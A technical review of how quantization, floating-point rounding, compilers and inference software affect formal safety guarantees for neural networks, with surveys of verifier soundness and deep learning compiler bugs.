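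Three controllers failed at both limits because the estimated ranges inside the network grew to about a billion. Narrowing one input range of a collision-avoidance network from four units to one was enough to find a solution. The guarantee may therefore depend on splitting the operating conditions into small pieces. The controllers came without error limits, so Lohar and colleagues chose plausible ones. A developer would need to derive the limit from a safety requirement before this proof could replace testing on the deployed model.

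This method does not yet scale to larger networks. In *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, Geyer, Freitag and colleagues at Airbus (2024) computed similar bounds for ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. The bounds grew so much with depth that they judged the analysis useless in practice. They instead required the low-precision network to choose the same class as the 32-bit floating-point network on every test image.

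ResNet18 met that requirement with 13 fractional bits, and a small network for handwritten digits met it with 11. When the program truncated every product instead of rounding to the nearest value, ResNet18 needed 21 fractional bits. Truncating only once, after adding up the exact products, reduced this to 18. Geyer and colleagues estimate that fixed point would allow 1,106 ResNet18 images per second on the FPGA they considered, compared with 243 for the fastest floating-point design that met the requirement.

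Ordinary 8-bit versions did much worse, agreeing with the reference on 85.8% of images for ResNet18 and only 54.7% for the digits. The low digit result is probably due more to the particular file than to 8-bit arithmetic, because Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found about 99% agreement for their own 8-bit digit classifiers. A faulty conversion could explain the difference. The file came from a public collection of models, so a developer who downloaded it would have had the same problem.

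Even perfect agreement on test images is weaker than the guarantee from Aster, which covers every input in range.

### More bits can change the decision back

It would be convenient if a property that holds at both high and low precision also held in between. Giacobbe and colleagues disprove this with a tiny network. One path through it halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5. For an input of 1.5, cutting off the digits that don't fit gives the following results:

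| Step | 1 fractional bit | 2 fractional bits | 3 fractional bits (exact here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 minus the result | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 × the result | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If the network acts whenever the last number is above 0.3, the one-bit and three-bit versions act and the two-bit version doesn't. The error bound still shrinks with every extra bit, but it guarantees the decision only when the number is further from the threshold than the possible error. With two bits, 0.375 is too close to 0.3 for that guarantee.

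To see how often this matters, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 890 neurons and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They tested its robustness by checking whether any change of one or two grey levels per pixel could make it misclassify an image. One verifier analysed the original network in exact real arithmetic, while their own tool reproduced the integer arithmetic of each quantized version. All the checks finished for 244 images.

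| Bits | Images classified correctly | Classified correctly and robust | Real-valued network robust, quantized one not | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

At least 21 of the 25 percentage points come from images that the 6-bit network misclassifies even without any disturbance. It misclassifies 26.6% of the images this way, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ruled it out. The 10-bit network is more worrying because it classifies more images correctly than the floating-point original, which scored 94.7%. Even so, the verdict on the original is wrong for the 10-bit network on one image in each direction. Some images were also robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and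 10.

A second experiment used a network that predicts students' mathematics scores. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 at every precision from 6 to 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues then computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differed only in gender. It was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits. If average error were the only metric, every version could meet Valot and colleagues' definition of semantics preservation, even though the 6-bit version is less fair.

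### How hard it is to verify an integer network

The method of Giacobbe and colleagues timed out at 7 bits and above on a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues later simplified the formulas that the solver receives, which made such checks up to a thousand times faster. For a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, they settled every case with the smallest disturbance they tried and 56% with a disturbance four times as large.

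Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear constraints is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard, and so probably harder, if the specification can refer to individual bits.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue that readers have misunderstood this theorem, and attribute the extra difficulty to the richer specification language. Their results suggest that the width of the numbers matters too. They prove that when the precision is fixed, the problem remains NP-complete even with specifications about individual bits. In the PSPACE proof, some neurons hold numbers with 2ᵏ bits, where k grows with the problem. No product uses arithmetic whose width grows this way, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid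 8-bit networks. In practice, they are difficult to verify because a solver may have to consider up to 256 steps for each 8-bit ReLU, compared with two straight pieces for an ordinary ReLU.

A developer may be more interested in how much a quantized network differs from the original than in the quantized network alone. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, bound this difference for every input in a region. They represent the possible values of all neurons as a geometric shape called a zonotope, which captures how errors in different neurons depend on one another. They tested ten collision-avoidance networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits.

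Their method took about a tenth of a second when each input could vary by 0.012, and its bounds had an average width of 1.4. When each input could vary by 0.102, even the best method they tested, an earlier one, gave an average width of 435. The region had grown less than ninefold in each direction, but the bounds were about three hundred times as wide. At the second-largest region, the zonotope bounds were almost identical for 6 and 10 bits, although 10-bit rounding is much finer, so they must mostly reflect the looseness of the analysis. All the regions surrounded a single test input, so covering a whole operating range would take very many such checks.

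Probabilistic guarantees may suit larger networks better. *SimCert* (2026) certifies with a stated probability that a compressed network behaves like the original. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes that its certificates cover both quantization and pruning. Valot and colleagues suggested stating a maximum probability of exceeding the error budget, and such a certificate could provide the evidence.

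### Flipped decisions behind a steady average

Quantization can change a network's answers without changing its average accuracy, for example by making 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore compared each quantized network's answers directly with those of its floating-point original. After ordinary 8-bit quantization, between 0.2% and 3.2% of test answers changed, depending on the network. At 16 bits, at most 0.1% changed.

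In simulated aircraft encounters using small collision-avoidance networks, an 8-bit version could produce flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the floating-point version. A single different advisory changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input, so small disagreements can build up. A different path isn't necessarily unsafe, and the comparison doesn't establish which network avoided collisions better.

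Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's remedy checks each answer while the network is running. Before deployment, a solver searches all possible inputs for the most confident answer on which the two networks could disagree. Any answer more confident than this bound must match the original network's. Otherwise, the program tries again with 12 bits, then 16, then full floating point. The final answer therefore always matches the original's, even for inputs outside the test set. They report that this reduces the average computation spent on multiplication by a factor of 3.8.

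This closes the gap that Valot and colleagues left to future research, but only for small networks, such as those with two layers of 50 neurons. The solver's bounds are also conservative. They guaranteed that the 8-bit networks' answers would match the original's for about 55% of test inputs on average, although the answers matched for nearly 99%. The method is less attractive for a real-time system because in the worst case it runs all four versions, which by the researchers' measure takes 1.8 times as much multiplication as running the floating-point network alone.

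### Training with the rounding included

The 8-bit results so far come mainly from post-training quantization, which converts a network after it has been trained. In quantization-aware training, the training program simulates the rounding so that the weights can adapt to it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen quantized three networks to 8 bits both ways. With quantization-aware training, the share of flipped answers fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, from 3.0% to 1.0% and from 0.5% to 0.1%.

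*TF-MLPNet* (2025) describes a network that separates voices in real time on small devices. Even with quantization-aware training, an all-8-bit version performed noticeably worse, partly because errors accumulated over time in its recurrent layers. The developers kept the first and last layers and the recurrent memory in a 16-bit floating-point format. The helicopter weight estimator, which also has recurrent layers, exceeded its error budget at 12 bits.

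Quantization-aware training uses floating-point weights to improve the behaviour of the integer network, so the integer network counts as the learned one. Its deviation from the floating-point version is therefore weak evidence about safety. It makes sense to test the integer network against correct answers and write the model description from it. The software team then does not need to justify any rounding, since correct integer code should reproduce the description exactly.

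A description of a quantized network's arithmetic needs much more detail than "8-bit". Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the biases and sums in floating point, while Giacobbe and colleagues convert everything to integers. Henzinger and colleagues add the bias before rescaling the sum, while Giacobbe and colleagues add it afterwards. Giacobbe and colleagues also describe their rounding both as rounding towards zero and as a shift to the right. Rounding −1.5 towards zero gives −1, but shifting to the right gives −2, so two programmers could follow the same paper and write programs with different outputs.

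The way weights are stored can cause similar trouble. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) describes an experiment with 8-bit graph neural networks. PyTorch stores each weight matrix with one row per output, but the verification tool's formula needed one row per input. The researchers had to transpose the matrices first, because otherwise the tool would have checked a different network.

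### Which evidence each effect needs

| Effect of quantization | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overflow in an accumulator | Implementation: a range analysis or a sufficient bit width |
| Order of integer additions | Implementation: proof that nothing overflows, or wrap-around with a final result that fits |
| Rounding rule, treatment of biases, matrix layout | Implementation: bit-exact comparison with the model description |
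| Rounding of weights and values, with a proven error inside the budget | Implementation: the proof, provided that the budget covers the property in question |
| The same rounding without such a proof | Learned function: repeat the verification on the integer network |
| Clipping at scales chosen from sample data | Learned function: show that the data covers the operating conditions |
| Quantization-aware training or any other retraining | Learned function: verify the integer network in full |

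The fourth row is the only one where evidence from the floating-point network carries over to a different set of weights. Published proofs support this transfer for controllers with up to tens of thousands of parameters and for small classifiers. For a large vision network, a developer currently has to treat post-training quantization like retraining and verify the integer network itself. The result is the same under EASA's guidance, which returns quantization to the learning V.

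The braking neuron shows why the learning team has to do this check. If the specified weights are 127 and −64, a C program can reproduce the integer neuron exactly and pass every comparison. The program still doesn't brake at 20 metres per second with a gap of 39.6 metres, although less than two seconds remain.

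## Whether formal proofs about a network hold for its code

At a closing speed of 20, a tester would catch the integer neuron's late braking only by trying a gap between 39.5 and 40 metres. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, so it doesn't depend on that kind of luck. Neural network verifiers are tools that try to prove properties of trained networks, and other tools prove that a program meets its specification. If the separation thesis is right, a developer should be able to combine the two kinds of proof:

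1. For every input in the region, the learned function f has the required property.
2. The program computes f.
3. Therefore, for every input in the region, the program's output has the required property.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is false for nearly every floating-point network. f is a function on real numbers, and a program that rounds after each operation computes a slightly different function, f̂. A proof about the code can show that the program performs certain floating-point operations in a certain order, so it is a proof about f̂. Connecting it to f requires showing that f̂(x) and f(x) differ by at most some ε everywhere in the region, and that f has the property by a margin greater than ε. This is the same error budget as before, but it must now hold for every input in the region instead of every sample in a test set.

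### Bounding outputs with intervals

The simplest verifiers use interval propagation. They replace each input with a range and calculate which outputs are possible. Suppose the closing speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second and the gap is between 30 and 32 metres. For the braking neuron, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the steps are:

- speed term: 0.5 × [19, 21] = [9.5, 10.5]
- gap term: −0.25 × [30, 32] = [−8, −7.5]
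- sum: [9.5 − 8, 10.5 − 7.5] = [1.5, 3]

ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the output is at least 1.5. This short calculation shows that the car brakes for all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and gap in those ranges.

With more layers the ranges become too wide. If two neurons in the next layer each copied this output and a third subtracted one copy from the other, the result would always be 0. Interval propagation gives [1.5, 3] − [1.5, 3] = [−1.5, 1.5], because it doesn't track that the two copies are equal. More elaborate verifiers keep formulas relating the neurons to one another, or split the region into smaller pieces and analyze each separately.

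A verifier also runs on a computer, so its own calculations are subject to rounding error. Verifiers usually account for this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact result in real arithmetic, but it might not contain the result that the deployed program returns.

On a hypothetical decimal machine that keeps three significant digits, a neuron adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and acts if the sum is above 100.5. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets exactly 1, then exactly 101, so it proves that the neuron acts. A program that starts with 100 gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. The next two additions also round to 100, so the neuron doesn't act. If the verifier had also started with 100, rounding its bounds outward, its interval would have been [100, 103]. That interval contains both answers, so the verifier would not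 have produced the proof.

### Verified images that the program misclassifies

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on that rounding can make a verified property false. The property was robustness, meaning that no image within a given distance of the original receives a different class. They used MIPVerify, a verifier meant to be sound (it never reports a false property as true) and complete (it can confirm every true property).

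Jia and Rinard trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. For each network, they picked 32 images that MIPVerify had verified as robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just verify its robustness, then searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image that the running network classified differently. They did this for five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU, and the search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

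The number of successes varied widely with the implementation. The Winograd algorithm, which speeds up convolution by reorganising the arithmetic, accounted for 32 of the 82, while plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor accounted for 8. The weights were identical, so changing the convolution routine after verifying the network would have changed which proofs were false.

Jia and Rinard adjusted the images to lie at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images. A less precise verifier, CROWN, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the dimmed ones. Its imprecision happened to leave room for rounding error. But when Jia and Rinard could choose the network as well as the input, they obtained false proofs from CROWN too.

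Jia and Rinard reject solving the problem with a safety margin, such as verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that such a margin is large enough, and for some networks it isn't. They also suggest quantizing the computation so that integer arithmetic makes the results exact, and recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which inference implementations their results apply to.

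### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-valued network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can return, including those that arise when the order of operations changes between runs.

They prove two main results about interval propagation, using nothing more complicated than a sum of fixed numbers:

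- An interval calculated in any order contains the exact real sum. It also contains the program's result if the program always uses one order and the verifier follows the same order with the same number format.
- If the environment may add the numbers in any order, there are sums for which a verifier that follows one particular order misses a result that the program could return.

The neuron on the decimal machine is an example of both. Verifiers that use more complex shapes than intervals have the same problem, because for a plain sum their calculations reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them doesn't help either. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable in general.

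To test whether differences between computing environments matter for existing verification tools, researchers built digit classifiers that react to the environment they run in and are designed to misclassify images in some environments. One of these networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it received one image at a time, and 98.11% on the same processor when it received ten at a time. Whether a safety proof holds for the code can therefore depend on batch size, which few engineers would expect.

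They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten missed the misbehaviour that depended on precision. For misbehaviour that depended on the order of addition, none missed the easiest case, six missed a harder one and all ten missed the hardest.

These results are less worrying for a developer who trained the network than for one who downloaded it. An ordinary network has no mechanism for detecting its environment and need not behave this way. The hardest ordering network also behaved normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so the verifiers missed a possible order there that nobody had observed. The precision test mostly paired a 64-bit verifier with a network that misbehaves in 32-bit arithmetic, a mismatch that a careful developer could avoid.

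As a remedy, Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is practically sound in a deterministic environment if it follows the program's order of operations and uses the same precision and rounding rules. This is realistic for plain C code. The two loops in `dense_7` fix the order of every addition, and a verifier could read that order from the source, as long as the compiler doesn't change it. The order is harder to establish on a graphics processor. According to *TAO* (2025), measurement tools such as FPRev can work out the order in which existing hardware and libraries accumulate sums. Some libraries make results reproducible, but this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering effort.

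### Bounding the rounding for every input

A developer can make a proof hold for the code by following the program's exact order of operations or by proving a limit on rounding error that is valid for every order. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, proves such a limit for networks of dense layers with ReLU.

The starting point is a well-known bound on the error in a sum of n products. If u is the largest relative error of one rounding, then apart from a minute allowance for numbers close to zero

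error ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × Σ|wⱼxⱼ|

In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for 128 inputs the factor is about 0.0000076. If the sizes of the products add up to 50, the computed sum is off by at most about 0.0004. In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, the same sum could be off by 3.2. The bound holds whatever order the program adds the products in, provided nothing overflows. Murray's method checks each layer for overflow, then carries the error forward to the next layer.

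The robustness check compares the scores of the best and second-best classes, or of the best class and any other. Let L be a limit on how fast the gap between two scores can shrink as the image changes, and d the distance to be covered. In real arithmetic the image is robust if the gap is larger than L × d. Murray's version requires

gap > L × d + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap at the original image and E₂ bounds it at every image within distance d.

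The size of the drawback depends strongly on the task. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified as robust.

| Images | Real arithmetic | Single precision, worst-case bound | Single precision, bound tightened by measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
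| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST ByClass) | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST Balanced) | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

The measurements in the last column come from running the network in double precision beforehand to see how far the single-precision values drift. The photographs do worst because their pixel values are large compared with the distance being certified, so rounding takes up more of the gap. In half precision, the method certified no images.

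Murray also asked whether the older check, which assumes real arithmetic, had been giving wrong answers in practice. For the digit, clothing and photograph networks as originally trained, a search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour at the usual distances. False certificates existed only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter to users. The search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that proofs about the real-valued function usually still hold when ordinary networks run in single precision.

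Murray then altered the weights in a way that hardly affected the networks' accuracy or their behaviour in real arithmetic, but made the rounding errors in the digit network about a million times larger. The older check, which other researchers had formally verified, still certified 9,549 of 10,000 digit images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the photographs, at least 370 of the certificates (7.9%) were false. Murray's own method certified none of the altered networks at the usual distances.

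This experiment poses a problem for the separation thesis. The program was the same before and after the change, and a reviewer would have approved it both times, but whether its rounding errors were harmless depended on the weights. A team that assures inference code without knowing the weights can therefore guarantee how the program rounds, but not that the rounding errors are small enough for a proof about the learned function f to hold for the code.

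Murray proved the theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The results came from a separate Python program that has no such proof. The theory also does not cover fused operators or specialised hardware routines, which are common in fast implementations.

### Verifying the C code directly

Another approach is to prove the property directly for the C program instead of for the real-valued network. General-purpose software verifiers can do this in principle because they reason about each floating-point operation as the processor performs it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues tested how well this works.

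One of their examples is SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. On real numbers it never decreases as x increases. In single precision it does:

| x | 1 + x | 1 + x after rounding | SoftSign after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

Single-precision numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it. The denominator in the second row falls exactly halfway between two of them and rounds up, which makes the quotient slightly too small.

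A drop of 0.00000006 matters to a proof, even though it will not cause an accident by itself. Verifiers often bound an increasing function by evaluating it only at the ends of an interval. If a verifier did that here with the program's own arithmetic, its lower bound would be above its upper bound.

Manino and colleagues assembled 912 problems, each pairing a C program with a property. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 problems and fails in the other 462. The researchers gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict for 11% of the problems and an incorrect one for 3%. For the rest, they ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error, or returned an inconclusive result.

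The tools performed very differently, which the averages don't show. CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but 121 of its 426 reports of a violation were false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 and made no mistakes. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe, which is the worst kind of error for a safety argument because nobody has a reason to look further.

Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, which had at most ten inputs, but less than 10% of the problems in each group of complete networks. The two groups taken from an annual competition for neural network verifiers were the hardest, at 3% and 0%, although their networks have at most a few hundred neurons. A developer could currently use these tools to check an activation function or a small layer of inference code, but not to prove that a useful network is safe.

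Some of the errors came from the mathematical library. The C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as exp to each implementation, and many verifiers have no specification of those results to work from. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's errors on the affected problems disappeared, but the number of problems it solved correctly hardly changed.

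Newer versions of verifiers have not improved steadily. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems with ten mistakes, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none. A faulty algorithm had earlier caused 295 incorrect verdicts and went unnoticed until the first edition of the benchmark appeared. Verifiers used in certification projects have bugs of their own, and would presumably have to be qualified as tools.

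The benchmark also provides some indirect evidence of how often real-valued results hold for the code. For 208 of the competition problems, neural network verifiers had found inputs that violate the property. Manino and colleagues ran those inputs through the C code and reproduced a violation in all but two problems. They could not check "safe" verdicts this way. For 125 competition problems, that verdict comes from verifiers that reason about real numbers, so the researchers had to assume that the proof holds for the code.

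### Stating which arithmetic a proof is about

Much of the confusion arises because a proof's users cannot tell which function it describes. VNN-LIB, the standard format for posing questions to neural network verifiers, had no way to specify the number type until Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) added one in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Users can now declare that a network takes and returns 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a separate variant interprets the same question over real numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues checked the standard's internal consistency with the proof checker Agda.

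The new standard can't specify what the network itself computes, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore leave a placeholder for a precise definition of each ONNX version. Until someone supplies that definition, the question refers to a computation that isn't precisely defined, even though the question itself is precise.

The same annual competition faces a practical version of this problem when one verifier proves a property and another presents an input that violates it. The organisers then have to decide which is right. Earlier editions allowed small deviations from the stated limits, so in principle both answers could count as correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. The organisers run the disputed input through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime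 on a processor, and the input refutes the proof only if it meets every condition exactly. If the output misses a condition by no more than 0.0001, the team that submitted the input still gets its points, but the opposing proof stands.

This makes the competition reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule makes the verdict on borderline cases independent of the implementation. The software that decides whether a proof was right is one piece of inference code. Murray also lists the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, among those that assume real arithmetic, so tools that scale well still tend not to be sound for floating-point arithmetic.

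*TorchLean*, which appeared in February 2026, uses one definition of a network with several kinds of arithmetic. It is written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. A developer defines a network much as in PyTorch, and TorchLean converts it into a graph of operators. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, train it and prove things about it, so there is no separate export that could change the network's meaning.

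| Arithmetic | Use | What remains to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Theorems about the mathematical network | That deployed arithmetic is close enough |
| Intervals and related bounds | Results for a whole region | Any operator whose rule has no proof yet |
| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | Theorems about accumulated error | That no overflow or invalid value occurs |
| Single precision, defined bit by bit in Lean | Running the network with fully specified rounding | That the processor behaves as defined |
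| Lean's built-in floating point | Fast execution | The implementation, which the proof checker cannot inspect |
| Routines for graphics processors | Faster execution | That each routine matches its operator, including the order of sums |

George, Cruden and colleagues proved in Lean that, for basic arithmetic, the bit-by-bit version gives the same results as rounded real arithmetic whenever all values stay finite. It is still an assumption that a physical processor behaves like the Lean version, but a reviewer can find that assumption written down. The corresponding assumption for a verified ONNX file rarely is.

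TorchLean does not yet produce strong proofs. On 30 robustness questions about a digit network, its checked methods proved at most 6, while an external tool whose results were not checked found bounds good enough for 13. Simple interval propagation proved none. The checker used Lean's fast built-in numbers for this experiment, so even the 6 proofs depend on arithmetic that the table lists as trusted.

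### From C to machine code

A proof about C source code may not hold for the compiled program, because the compiler can reorder or fuse operations in ways that invalidate it. Switching off optimisation reduces this risk, but a reviewer then has to trust that the setting has the intended effect.

A verified compiler offers stronger evidence. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved with Rocq that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source prescribes, including its floating-point operations. The proof takes the C program as given, so it doesn't show that a generator such as ACETONE translated the network correctly. It also doesn't cover graphics processors or hand-written assembly, which ACETONE's fastest version contains.

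Building such a compiler used to take specialists years. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI coding agents working in parallel ported one to Lean in six weeks. TorchLean also uses Lean, so a researcher could in principle define in one system what a network, its C code and the compiled program each compute, and prove that all three agree. For a small dense network on a simple processor, the remaining step would be to prove a bound on rounding error like Murray's.

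Even a complete chain of this kind would depend on the weights. A verified compiler would preserve the rounding errors of Murray's altered networks exactly, because the source code prescribes them. Each retraining would require a new rounding analysis, although the program and the proof of its compilation could stay the same.

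## Defect surveys and failures in deployed systems

Proving that compiled code computes what the network's description specifies is worth the effort only if the code would otherwise be wrong fairly often. Nobody publishes a failure rate for either the inference code or the learned function in deployed networks. The evidence on inference code comes from bug reports about mainstream tools, experiments in which researchers converted real models, and a few service failures that companies have explained publicly. The most detailed accounts of failures in the learned function come from crashes and recalls of automated vehicles.

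### Crashes and silent errors

A deep learning compiler turns a trained network into fast code for a particular processor, which is much harder than filling in C templates. In 2021 Shen and colleagues surveyed 603 bugs in three such compilers, TVM, Glow and nGraph. About a quarter of the bugs led to wrong outputs, according to figures cited in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

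Wrong outputs are more dangerous than crashes. Most crashes in these surveys happen while a tool is converting or compiling the network, before the model is deployed. When the tool finishes normally and the network returns a plausible but incorrect number, nobody will notice the error unless they compare that number with the correct one.

Later surveys cover more tools. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, sampled 200 closed issues from the converters that turn PyTorch and TensorFlow models into ONNX files. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied TorchDynamo, the part of PyTorch's compiler that reads the user's Python program. Li and colleagues counted compiler bugs that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes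 a tool that generates test cases for TVM and ONNX Runtime.

| Where the bugs came from | Bugs | Crashes | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front ends of TVM, Glow and nGraph (Shen and colleagues) | 359 | 226 (63%) | 100 (28%) |
| ONNX converters (Jajal and colleagues) | 200 | 112 (56%) | 65 (33%) |
| TorchDynamo (Yuan and colleagues) | 123 | 88 (72%) | 28 (23%) |
| PyTorch compiler, high priority only (Li and colleagues) | 138 | 58 (42%) | 57 (41%) |
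| TVM and ONNX Runtime, found by automatic testing | 42 | 36 (86%) | 6 (14%) |

The share of wrong outputs depends heavily on how the researchers found the bugs. Developers probably treat silent errors as more urgent, which would explain the 41%. Yuan and colleagues note that crashes are easier to notice and report, so public bug trackers probably understate the share of silent errors.

These counts are also a poor measure of danger. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the compiler ignores a programmer's own definition of when two objects are equal, which is a real defect, but a braking network does not need this feature. None of these projects follows a safety standard such as DO-178C, and many of their bugs are in code that handles arbitrary Python programs. A restricted code generator leaves that code out.

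In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs that run language models. More than 35% did not cause a crash, but these included hangs, slow responses and missing features as well as wrong answers. Of the 136 bugs that appeared during installation, 132 caused crashes.

Automatic testing is much worse at finding silent errors than at finding crashes. Li and colleagues ran five leading test tools against a benchmark of known silent errors in PyTorch's compiler, and together the tools found 33.8% of them. They found none of the errors that arise when the compiler translates the user's program into a graph of operators. A developer deploying one network has an easier task, because comparing the compiled network's outputs with those of the trained version would expose many of the errors that a general search of the compiler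 misses.

But even that comparison can miss errors that appear only on a later call. PyTorch caches compiled code and attaches conditions, called guards, that should trigger a new compilation when something relevant changes. Suppose a compiler hard-codes the braking neuron's first weight as 0.25, and an engineer then corrects the weight to 0.5. If no guard covers the weight, the program continues to brake too late even though the stored weight is now right. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) examines this general type of error, in which earlier calls affect a later result. The researchers searched the PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore bug trackers and found 135 candidate reports before removing irrelevant ones. Plain C code compiled once, with its weights, has no such cache.

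### How often conversion changes a model

A bug count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many conversions succeeded. Jajal and colleagues measured the rate by converting real models from the Hugging Face website. The converted model behaved differently from the original in 20 of 1,605 cases, or about 1%. The same happened in 320 of 3,544 cases, or 9%, for artificial networks that a program had generated to exercise unusual combinations of operators.

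The study counted a model as failing if any output differed by 0.0000001 or more. By that standard, even the generated C code for the helicopter weight estimator would have failed, although it was well within its error budget. The 1% is therefore the rate of detectable differences, and the rate of harmful ones is presumably lower. However, Jajal and colleagues tested the real models on sample inputs that came with them, which may not have exposed every problem.

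Converting directly between frameworks can go much worse. In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) converted three image classifiers between four frameworks in every direction. Of the 36 conversions, 11 failed outright and 15 produced models that gave some images different labels. The way images were prepared was a factor in nine cases. Frameworks scale pixel values differently, so a correctly converted network can receive the wrong numbers. This is the same kind of mistake as giving the braking neuron a speed in kilometres per hour, and testing the network's code alone would not find it.

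Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *OODTE*, tested the standard tool that simplifies an ONNX model before deployment. It crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of 130 networks under its default settings, and 34 networks gave different outputs after being simplified. Most of the changes were tiny, and no classifier's top label changed for any image. The 0.02% reported for several classifiers represents a change in the ten highest-ranked labels for one of the 5,500 test images.

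Louloudakis and Rajan argue that the outputs should not differ, because the tool does not change the number format. But some of its steps merge two operations into one. This changes the rounding, which could swap labels with nearly equal scores. Rounding is a less plausible explanation for one version of ResNet-50, where 13% of the top-ten rankings changed. Louloudakis and Rajan attribute that case to a silent upgrade of the file format.

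The object detector results are more relevant to a vehicle. The simplified YOLOv3 detector still found nearly all the same objects, with precision and recall above 99%, but its boxes overlapped the original ones by only 85% on average. If a car estimates distance from the lower edge of a box, that difference could use up much of the error budget without affecting the detection score.

### Language models that run but answer badly

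Developers often change the programs that serve language models to many users, under constant pressure to make them faster. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 silent errors from two of the most popular programs, vLLM and SGLang. In one error, vLLM ran the model Gemma 3 with a mistake in its attention mechanism, which determines how much each word influences the others. When asked for the price of a sandwich order, the model output $29 in a reference program and $100 in vLLM. Its score on a common benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and the developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

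Gu and colleagues analysed the 70 errors that developers had already resolved:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving program itself, such as its scheduling of requests | 30.6% |
| The definition or configuration of the model | 25.5% |
| Specialised routines for graphics processors | 24.5% |
| Rounding, with no mistake in the program's logic | 19.4% |

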